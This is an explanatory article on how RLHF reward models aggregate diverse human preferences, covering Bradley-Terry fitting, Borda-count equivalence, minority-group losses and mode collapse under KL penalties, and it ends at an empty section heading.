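# Sampling and reward-model methods for representing diverse human preferences

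## What is a reward model, and whose preferences does it learn?

A reward model is a program that learns from human choices how to give each answer to a prompt a numerical score. AI companies use reward models to train language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People can usually tell which of two answers they like better, but nobody has written that judgement down as a formula, and no company could pay people to judge every answer a language model produces during training. So the company collects a limited number of human choices, fits a reward model to them, and trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

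A reward model gives each answer a single score, but the people whose choices it learns from may disagree about length, tone, politics or when a chatbot should refuse. The field of pluralistic alignment studies this problem and aims to train AI systems to accommodate differing human values and preferences.

### The three steps of RLHF

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), a paper from OpenAI, combined the method's main parts and applied them to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that became standard, which was used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

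The process begins with supervised fine-tuning. Annotators write good answers to prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and the developer trains a language model to imitate these answers. The resulting model already follows instructions fairly well and later serves as the reference model.

Next comes reward fitting. The fine-tuned model generates several answers to each prompt and annotators compare them. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and the researchers then split each ranking into pairs. The reward model itself is usually a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced with one that returns a single number. To get from choices to numbers, the developer needs an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt x and answers A and B with rewards r(x, A) and r(x, B),

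P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 means an even chance, and a gap of 2 means that A wins about 88% of the time. Fitting means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible or, equivalently, that minimise

loss = − average of log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

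over all the comparisons. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves this loss unchanged. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, comparisons can therefore only ever reveal differences in reward. A score of 3 means nothing by itself.

In the last step, policy training, the developer adjusts the language model with a reinforcement-learning algorithm. "Policy" is the name for the language model during this stage, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

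average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model),

where y is an answer drawn from the policy. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the weight β sets how much that movement costs. Without the penalty the policy can wander off to strange answers, unlike anything the annotators saw, for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

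*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the policy directly on human choices, without a separate reward model. It uses the exact formula for the best policy under the same objective. In that formula, an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and under the reference model, plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves a loss that involves only the policy.

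Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. For mathematics and code, developers can often check an answer automatically, but no automatic check exists for whether a story is engaging, and people differ most on questions of that sort. Many teams now also have AI models compare responses. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models.

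### What 70% does and does not reveal

Suppose 100 annotators each compare answers A and B once, and 70 choose A. Write d for the reward gap. The average loss is

− 0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log σ(−d),

which is smallest when σ(d) = 0.7. Solving for d gives ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

Two very different populations can produce this fitted gap of 0.85. In the first, everyone leans mildly towards A and would pick it seven times out of ten. In the second, 70 out of 100 people would always choose A and the other 30 would always choose B, perhaps with strong feelings. Both populations produce identical records, so the fitted gap is the same. It is a fair summary of each person's preference in the first population, but of nobody's in the second.

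Asking the same people again would distinguish the two populations, but collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not. In the lukewarm population, a person gives the same answer twice with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, whereas in the divided one everyone gives the same answer both times. To detect this difference, the developer must ask people more than once and record who gave each answer.

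### Who the annotators are

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It chose them partly for how often their rankings matched those of its own researchers. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American, and about three quarters were under 35. In their paper, Ouyang and colleagues list the contractors, the researchers who wrote the instructions and the customers who supplied the prompts under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", and they say that no one system can match everyone's preferences at once.

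Anthropic's early data came from an even narrower group. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 workers in the United States produced about 80% of the comparisons at first. Anthropic let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It also asked how strongly they preferred their chosen answer, but used these ratings only to discard the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight.

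Later public datasets draw on many more people. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that Nvidia's dataset has over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents the Community Alignment dataset, which has 3,603 annotators in five countries. The public knows little about the data behind leading commercial models, except that professional workforces produce most of it.

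### How often they disagree

People comparing texts to train reward models have disagreed from the start. Ziegler and colleagues had people pick the best of four texts, and even the researchers, who shared an understanding of the task, often chose differently from one another. OpenAI's next summarisation project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), had people compare pairs of texts, and more than a quarter of judgements conflicted.

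| Work | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with one another, best of four | about 60% (chance: 25%) |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Annotators with one another, pairs | 72% (chance: 50%) |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who supplied training data, with one another | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | A separate group who supplied none | 77.3% |
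| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers with annotators, pairs | about 63% |

The rows measure somewhat different things, so small differences between them mean little. OpenAI hired people who agreed with its researchers, but the separate group, which was not screened this way, agreed slightly more often. This suggests that the screening does not explain the agreement.

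These rates do not show how many questions divide people. Measuring that requires several annotators per pair, and most InstructGPT comparisons had only one, to save money. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two datasets with several annotators per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred opposite answers, leaving out cases where everybody was indifferent or nearly so. By that standard, annotators diverged on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's.

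Little of this reaches the reward model. The loss above uses only a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, so the annotator's identity becomes part of the hidden context, meaning anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Developers often remove the disagreement as well. Many take a majority vote on each pair before fitting, and both MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were released with only the combined labels. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgements on each pair, unless even those differed too much. In that case they discarded the pair, reasoning that the task was probably "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something.

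Such filtering makes annotators seem to agree more than they did. The HelpSteer3 team reports a Cohen's κ of 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and attributes this partly to the filtering. Zhang and colleagues kept every judgement in the older HelpSteer2 and got 0.389. HelpSteer2's annotators scored answers separately instead of comparing them, so filtering may not explain the whole difference, but it probably explains much of it.

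### Noise, taste and values

Whether it matters that disagreement disappears depends on the kind of disagreement. Some is noise, such as slips, fatigue, guesses, and choices the same person would not repeat. Some is taste, such as a settled liking for short answers, and some reflects differing values, meaning settled views about what an AI system ought to do. Averaging is the right treatment for noise, but averaging tastes or values overrules some people.

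Noise is common. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite a finding that annotators contradict themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of pairs, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% after discussing them. They may have overlooked things at first, though people also tend to conform when they discuss their answers.

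Still, most of the disagreement does not seem to be noise. Zhang and colleagues read samples of pairs on which annotators disagreed and sorted the causes into ten kinds, several of which could apply to one pair. Verbosity contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. One MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and annotators split over a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Underspecified prompts contributed to about a fifth of cases in each dataset, and errors in the answers contributed to 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Other disagreements look more like differences in values, such as whether a chatbot should help design a video game about overthrowing the US government. The sorting involves judgement, and the researchers who did it agreed with each other only moderately.

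*Safe RLHF* (2023) found that annotators agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69% and 66.5%. This could be because people see the same merits in an answer but weigh them differently, which is a difference of values, or because narrower questions are easier.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field too readily treats disagreement between annotators as diversity of preferences. It points out that people routinely answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and that annotators probably do too. Other annotators have stable preferences but interpret the question differently. For example, "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another, which calls for a better question. In experiments on two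 datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. So noise does not reliably cancel out, and a method that preserved every annotator's choices would preserve a lot of it. This is a serious objection to treating all disagreement as diversity, but it does little to support using a single score, which contains the same noise.

### Three aims for a pluralistic model

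Even if the genuine disagreements could be identified, it is still not obvious what a model should do with them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out three possible aims. Suppose a city's residents are asked whether to ban cars from its centre, and 70% say yes.

- **Overton pluralism** means covering the whole range of reasonable answers, so the model sets out the case for the ban and the case against. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population agree with it.
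- **Steerable pluralism** means that the model can faithfully answer from a given viewpoint, such as that of a culture, a school of thought or a particular set of values. A user who asks for the opponents' view gets it undiluted.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. The model says yes in 70% of its replies and no in 30%.

If a model is meant to present all reasonable views, somebody must decide which views are reasonable, and a bad decision gives fringe views false balance. Steering a model by broad group labels encourages stereotypes. A model that matches the views of a population will repeat its harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are, and for a chatbot with users around the world it is unclear which population to match.

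The three aims also suit different kinds of disagreement. Steering seems to suit matters of taste, such as reply length. A user who likes short answers gains little from a model that is brief 30% of the time at random, or from a single reply that tries to cover every reasonable length. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalisation as a form of steering. The Overton aim looks more attractive for contested public questions, while matching a distribution is mostly useful for simulating a population, as in piloting a survey. These three aims remain the field's usual vocabulary. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps them and adds that researchers should state whether success is defined by the judgements of a whole population, a country or a subgroup.

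Standard RLHF does not directly optimize for any of the three, and it may work against the last. Sorensen and colleagues compared language models before and after alignment training on multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and a personality test. In all but one comparison, the aligned model's answers were further from the human distribution. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance from American survey answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53. By the same measure, Japanese and American respondents are 0.26 apart. The aligned models had also undergone supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison does not isolate the reward model's effect.

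## Why does fitting one reward to many people favour the majority?

When 70 of 100 annotators choose answer A over answer B, training settles on the reward gap that predicts a 70% chance of A winning. It does the same when the annotators come from groups that want different things. Suppose group 1 supplies a share s₁ of the comparisons and its members choose A with probability p₁, and likewise for the other groups. Then A wins a randomly chosen comparison with probability

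p = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + …

and the loss is smallest when the reward gap d satisfies σ(d) = p. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, call this implicit averaging. No developer has to choose it. It follows from using a loss that has no place for the annotator's identity.

Each group's weight is its share of the comparisons, not its share of the users. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of Anthropic's early comparisons, so they had about 80% of the weight. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a paper on how reward models treat African American Language, notes that little is known about who annotates most reward datasets. Outsiders therefore usually can't work out each group's weight.

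With more than two answers, a single reward may not be able to match everyone's combined preferences, because the fit averages probabilities and not rewards. Suppose half the annotators have rewards of 0, 2 and 4 for answers A, B and C, and the other half are indifferent. B then beats A 69% of the time and C beats B 69% of the time, and each result requires a reward gap of 0.80. These gaps add up to 1.60 between C and A, but C beats A only 74% of the time, which requires a gap of 1.05. No set of three scores matches all three results, so the fitted reward has to be a compromise. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a mixture of groups need not follow the Bradley-Terry model even if every group does.

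### The compromise is a voting rule

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a single reward fitted to many people's preferences ranks answers in order of Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the equivalent voting rule in 18th-century France.

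The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, nudging the score of any one answer must leave the loss flat. The slope of the loss with respect to an answer's score is proportional to that answer's predicted average win rate minus its actual one, so at the minimum the two are equal. Now define

f(t) = average over the alternatives z of σ( t − r(z) ),

the predicted average win rate of an answer with score t. This function is the same for every answer, and it rises with t. Each answer's Borda count equals f of its reward, so a higher Borda count always goes with a higher reward.

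*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Shirali and colleagues show that the result also holds for DPO, where the answer whose probability rises most relative to the reference model is the one with the highest Borda count.

With two answers, the one with the higher Borda count is simply the one that most comparisons favour. With three or more, the Borda winner can lose to another answer head to head. Siththaranjan and colleagues give this example:

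| Answer | Utility to each person | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

A beats B and C with 60% of the vote each, and its average utility is more than double B's. But B beats C with 90% of the vote, and that large margin gives B the highest Borda count (treating an answer's comparison with itself as a tie). So "favours the majority" is only roughly right. As Halpern and colleagues put it, Borda rewards breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and the classic complaint is that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

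Shirali and colleagues found a case of this in a real survey. The Pew Research Center asked 5,101 participants how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each option. The third option had the highest Borda count, although each group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward across people. Shirali and colleagues chose this question as an illustration, so it does not show how common such cases are.

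### Where the theorem stops applying

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe how, if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the other.

Borda counts also depend on which answers the developer chooses to compare. Shirali and colleagues found that for 306 of 1,519 Pew questions, a different mix of alternatives would change the Borda ranking, even with infinite data.

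Many developers take a majority vote before fitting, which produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule. It ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example above, it would put A first, which is also the best answer on average. But it is worse than Borda for a group that is always outvoted, because a 70–30 split enters the training data as 100–0, with no record of the 30%.

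### When averaging gives the right order

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, under a mild technical condition, the fitted reward ranks answers by their average utility across people if individual deviations from that average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer.

Suppose answer A has a higher average than answer B. Deviations from these averages are as likely to favour one as the other, so A wins more than half of their direct comparisons. Against any third answer, A has the higher average and the same spread of deviations as B, so it wins at least as often as B does. A therefore has a higher Borda count.

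Slips and fatigue plausibly fit this description, since they affect every answer in about the same way. Lasting differences between groups often do not, because the disagreement may centre on one answer that a few people value enormously and the others would rather skip.

### The college-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues open their paper with such a case. A company builds a chatbot to help high-school students apply to college and asks its customers which responses they find helpful, including whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather see something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users end up slightly better off, but low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

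The paper suggests that 80% of users might be high-income but puts no figures on the stakes. Suppose each high-income user loses 1 unit from seeing the grant information and each low-income user gains 10. The average effect is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2,

so including the information does more good than harm. But if everyone picks the answer they prefer, the information loses 80% of its comparisons, and the fitted reward gap is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. Policy training then pushes the chatbot away from mentioning the grant.

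The second calculation doesn't use the 10 units that each low-income student gains. If they gained 1,000 units each, the gap would still be −1.39. If they gained only 2, the average effect would be a loss of 0.4 and leaving the information out would be the right decision, but the comparisons would be the same.

Noisy choices help a little. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with these utilities, high-income users pick the grant information 27% of the time, because they barely mind it. The gap shrinks to about −0.34 but still has the wrong sign.

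### Other kinds of hidden context

Income is a problem in this example because it is hidden context. If students mentioned their family's income in the prompt, the reward model could learn to score the grant information highly for some students and not for others.

Besides facts about the annotator, Siththaranjan and colleagues count random errors, details that only the annotator can observe, and differences in the instructions annotators received as hidden context. They tested the effect of instructions on Anthropic's early data, in which some comparisons record which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. In the original data, the prompts revealed which instruction applied, and reward models learned to apply the appropriate standard to each prompt. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard, so that the prompt no longer revealed which one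 applied.

The paper then tested reward models on pairs of answers to 187 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on helpfulness and 25.1% for one trained on both. A developer would presumably want serious harm to rule an answer out, however helpful it is, but averaging lets helpfulness outweigh harm in a quarter of cases. The paper proposes distributional preference learning, in which the reward model returns a range of scores for each answer, so that such conflicts become visible.

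### Intense preferences count for little

Borda ignores the size of the low-income students' gain because it uses only how each person ranks the answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile, which is its position in each person's own ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, averaged over people. Nobody can contribute more than 1, however much is at stake for them.

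Percentiles also change little near the extremes, even when utility changes a lot. For someone whose utilities follow a bell curve, improving an answer from average to one standard deviation above average moves it from the 50th percentile to the 84th. An equal improvement from two standard deviations above average to three moves it only from about the 98th to the 99.9th. An excellent answer therefore scores barely higher than a very good one, and a disastrous answer barely lower than a bad one.

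Limiting the weight of strong preferences looks like a defect in the college example, but it can also protect people. If the grant information were instead a conspiracy theory that a fifth of users love and the rest mildly dislike, with the same utilities, maximising the average would have the chatbot spread the theory. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be "quite dangerous". There is also no agreed way to measure one person's gain against another's loss. Whether the limit is good or bad depends on why people feel strongly. Needing money for college seems a much better reason than enjoying a conspiracy theory, but a record of choices doesn't distinguish between them.

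### Why annotators can gain by misreporting

Even with a cap on intensity, people can gain by lying about the order of their preferences. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, A, C. If everyone is honest, A has the highest Borda count. The minority can make B win by falsely ranking A last.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 80% | 70% | 0% |
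| The minority claims to prefer C to A | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| The majority also claims to prefer C to B | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The figures are average win rates against the other two answers. When the minority lies, B ranks first. If the majority lies too, A returns to first place, but C, which everybody likes least, now ranks above B.

Voting theorists have long known about this weakness of Borda. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examine methods designed for diverse preferences and find that these are vulnerable too. Methods that respond to the intensity of people's preferences give them a reason to overstate it. When a method maximises the annotators' average estimated reward, for example, a single dishonest annotator can ruin its policy almost completely by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including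 that annotator, cares about.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if no annotator can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, then in the worst case the policy achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility, where k is the number of annotators. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, by which a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. They can do much better with extra assumptions about the available policies, and propose taking a median of the annotators' estimated rewards, which leaves only a small incentive to lie.

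People gain from misreporting their preferences only if they care what the finished model does and can guess how others will answer. Few contractors hired to compare responses probably meet both conditions. An organised group of users rating a public chatbot is a more realistic worry.

### The MaxMin-RLHF impossibility theorem

Chakraborty and colleagues use the averaging formula to show that a single reward must fall short of what a group wants by at least a certain amount. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer, that each answer's feature vector has length at most D, and that data are unlimited. They also assume that a single set of weights, φ*, reproduces the whole population's mixture of choices. This last assumption is strong, because Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of Bradley-Terry groups is generally not Bradley-Terry.

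Write φ_u for the weights that fit group u alone, and s_u for the group's share of the comparisons. Lemma 1 states that

‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − s_u) / 4D.

Here ε measures how distinctive group u's choices are. It is the distance from u to some reference group, minus the largest distance from that reference group to any of the remaining groups. With only two groups, ε is the distance between them. If one group chooses A 20% of the time and the other chooses it 90% of the time, ε is 0.7.

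The derivation has two steps. First, the mixture is closer to the groups that supply more data, which gives the factor 1 − s_u. If the group that chooses A 20% of the time supplies a tenth of the comparisons, the mixture chooses A 83% of the time, a difference of 0.63. If that group supplies half, the mixture chooses A 55% of the time, and the difference is 0.35. Second, there is a limit to how fast choice probabilities can change as the weights change, so a large difference in choices requires a large difference in weights.

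Theorem 1 extends this to the policy. It defines a group's alignment gap as how much worse the shared policy scores on the group's own objective, reward minus KL penalty, than a policy trained for that group alone. The lower bound is

alignment gap ≥ λ ε² (1 − s_u)² / (64 β² L D²),

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix and L is a constant that depends on how improbable the policy can make an answer. The published statement has ε(1 − s_u) without the squares, but the proof squares the bound from Lemma 1, so the squared version is the one it supports. In both versions the guaranteed gap grows as a group becomes more distinctive and shrinks as its share of the data rises. The size of the bound is less informative. If some features duplicate others, λ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

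The term "minority" can mislead, because in the proof it means the group whose preferences lie furthest from the rest, whatever its size. A group supplying 70% of the data could qualify, although its large share would make the bound small.

"Impossibility" here means that one policy trained on one reward cannot be the best policy for every group when the groups want different things. The same is true of a single policy produced any other way. The method that Chakraborty and colleagues recommend, which learns a reward for each group and trains the policy for whichever group is worst off, also leaves most groups with a policy that isn't their ideal. The theorem does not show that a single reward serves minorities worse than other compromises do. It also does not apply to a reward model that takes the user's group as an input, which can give different groups different scores.

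### Testing it with simulated users

Experiments in the same paper give a better idea of how much a minority can lose. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play two groups of users. One group preferred answers an elementary-school student could easily understand, and the other preferred answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. The researchers trained a single reward model on each of several mixes of the two groups' preferences and checked how often it predicted each group's choices.

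| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% |

At 10:1, the reward model is less accurate for the minority than random guessing, which would score 50%. Minority accuracy falls by 21.6 points between 1:1 and 2:1, but by only another 6.8 points between 2:1 and 10:1. Implicit averaging explains this pattern. When two groups want opposite things, the reward model already favours a group with two thirds of the data in the typical comparison, and a larger share only widens the margin.

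The majority gains 4.8 points, while the minority loses 28.4. The overall column averages the two groups as if they were equally large. Weighting them 10:1, as in the training data, gives an overall accuracy of 68.9%, almost the same as the 68.6% at 1:1. A developer whose test set had the same mix of people as the training set would therefore see no sign of the minority's loss in the overall accuracy.

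The loss carried over to the trained policies. The researchers compared these with the original language model on 50 prompts, again using GPT-4 as the judge. By the minority's standard, the policy trained on the 1:1 mix won 52% of the time and the one trained on the 10:1 mix won 45%. By the majority's standard, the figures were 56% and 55%. Fifty prompts are too few to draw a conclusion from one such difference, but the minority's win rate also fell in two other pairs of groups, one split over length and the other over friendliness.

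The researchers simulated these groups and wrote their preferences to clash. No published study appears to have repeated the test with real annotators. A clean version would need people from known groups to compare the same answers. Two widely used datasets don't allow that, because PRISM has only one participant per conversation and HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators (*Whose Gold?*, 2026). Real groups would also be less uniform than GPT-4 following a one-sentence instruction. In one set of human judgements that *Whose Gold?* analyses, two experts judging the same item disagreed 50.1% of the time, with ties allowed as an answer. The drop for a real minority would probably be smaller than the one in the table.

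The nearest evidence from real people comes from *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), which compared seven open reward models with the opinions of 60 demographic groups in Pew surveys. Elle had each model score every possible answer to a survey question, converted the scores to percentages, and measured how close these were to each group's answers. How closely they matched depended mostly on the model, but the order of the groups was fairly consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education, while people with more extreme political views were among the worst matched. Averaging would be expected to serve people at the extremes badly, but Elle did not vary who supplied the training data, so the models may equally have picked up these leanings from their pretraining text.

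## Can training erase minority preferences even when the reward is accurate?

Training can erase minority preferences even when the reward model correctly records a 70–30 split between answers A and B, because the model supplies only scores and training pushes the policy toward high-scoring answers. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives A, because any chance of giving B lowers the average reward. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that even the smallest majority has this effect, so a few people changing their minds could flip the policy from always A to always B.

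With the penalty, how much of the minority's preference survives depends on the weight β and on the reference model.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a given prompt, write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives answer y, and π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability. Written out answer by answer, the objective of policy training is

sum over y of π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

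At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another must gain nothing. So the value of a little extra probability, which is r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β, has to be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the formula that DPO rearranges. For two answers Z cancels:

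π(A)/π(B) = [ π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) ] × exp( (r(A) − r(B))/β ).

An accurate reward model gives A and B a reward gap of ln(7/3), so the last factor is (7/3)^(1/β).

| Reference model's split, A to B | β | Odds of A | Policy gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 7/3 | 70% |
| 50/50 | 0.1 | (7/3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,784 | 99.98% |
| 90/10 | 1 | 9 × 7/3 = 21 | 95.5% |
| 10/90 | 1 | 7/3 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.26 | 20.6% |
| 10/90 | 0.1 | 4,784 ÷ 9 ≈ 532 | 99.8% |

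A small β exaggerates the majority's preference. A skewed reference model pulls the policy towards the answers that model already tended to write, regardless of who prefers them. In the fourth row, the policy mostly gives the answer that 70% of people rejected. Lowering β overcomes that skew, but then the policy almost never gives the answer the minority prefers. If the reference model favours A by 90 to 10, no value of β brings A's share below 90%.

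Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, and calculate that at 0.1 an 80–20 split in preferences becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. These figures are for rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so values of β from systems that rescale their rewards aren't comparable.

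Researchers disagree about the cause. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss to the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward. The formula mostly supports the second explanation, since removing the penalty makes the collapse complete. However, the penalty does add the reference model's skew. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) separate the same two effects in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. If two answers have equal rewards, the policy keeps them in the reference model's ratio whatever β is, so a 90/10 skew survives even when people are evenly divided.

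### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, introduced the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which training drives the probability of a minority's answer towards zero. They attribute this mainly to the reference model. If it gives B almost no probability, training with an accurate reward at β = 1 will not restore B.

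Xiao and colleagues looked for this in two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating two answers to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. The reference model very often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's predicted shares were more even. They suspect that length is responsible. A language model calculates an answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or pieces of words), so longer answers are usually less probable. If each extra token has a probability of one half, an answer ten tokens longer is about 1,000 times less likely.

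This is weaker evidence about opinions than it looks. A model can express one opinion in thousands of wordings, and how often users see that opinion depends on the total probability of all of them. A particular long answer may be very improbable even when the model often expresses the view it contains.

Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't remove the skew. Stopping training early reduces the skew but doesn't correct the objective that causes it.

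### Preference matching

Their remedy is to replace the KL penalty with a term that makes the policy reproduce the reward model's own proportions, so that π(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)). They call this preference matching. To find the term, suppose that it is some function R of the probability the policy gives an answer. The argument about moving a sliver of probability now requires

r(y) + R(π) + π R′(π) = the same constant for every answer.

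If the policy matches the reward model, then r(y) equals log π(y) plus a constant. Substituting this gives

R(π) + π R′(π) = − log π + constant.

The left side is the derivative of π R(π). Integrating and dividing by π leaves

R(π) = − log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The two constants add the same amount to the objective for every policy, so we can drop them. This leaves a bonus of − log π, which is larger for rarer answers. Its average is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability.

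In the 70/30 example, A gets a bonus of 0.36 and B a bonus of 1.20. The difference, 0.85, exactly cancels A's advantage in reward, so the policy gains nothing by moving further towards A.

Preference matching is equivalent to a KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference model that gives every possible answer the same probability. This removes both distortions, but it also removes what kept the policy writing normal language. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. If all the nonsense had the same score, a million good answers would each have to score about 200 points higher to get half of the probability together.

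The experiments confirmed the problem. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, and a high value usually means unnatural text. OPT-1.3B's perplexity was about 7 after standard RLHF and 2,344 after preference matching. Llama-2-7B's figures were much closer, at 5.5 and 7.2.

Xiao and colleagues therefore proposed a conditional version. Text whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold gets the −log π bonus, and other text gets an ordinary KL penalty with weight 1. They prove that the policy then matches the reward model's proportions among the answers above the threshold. But they tried thresholds of 0.1 to 0.5, and hardly any hundred-token answer is that probable. So the code presumably applies the threshold to each token, while the proof covers only whole answers.

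### What the experiments found

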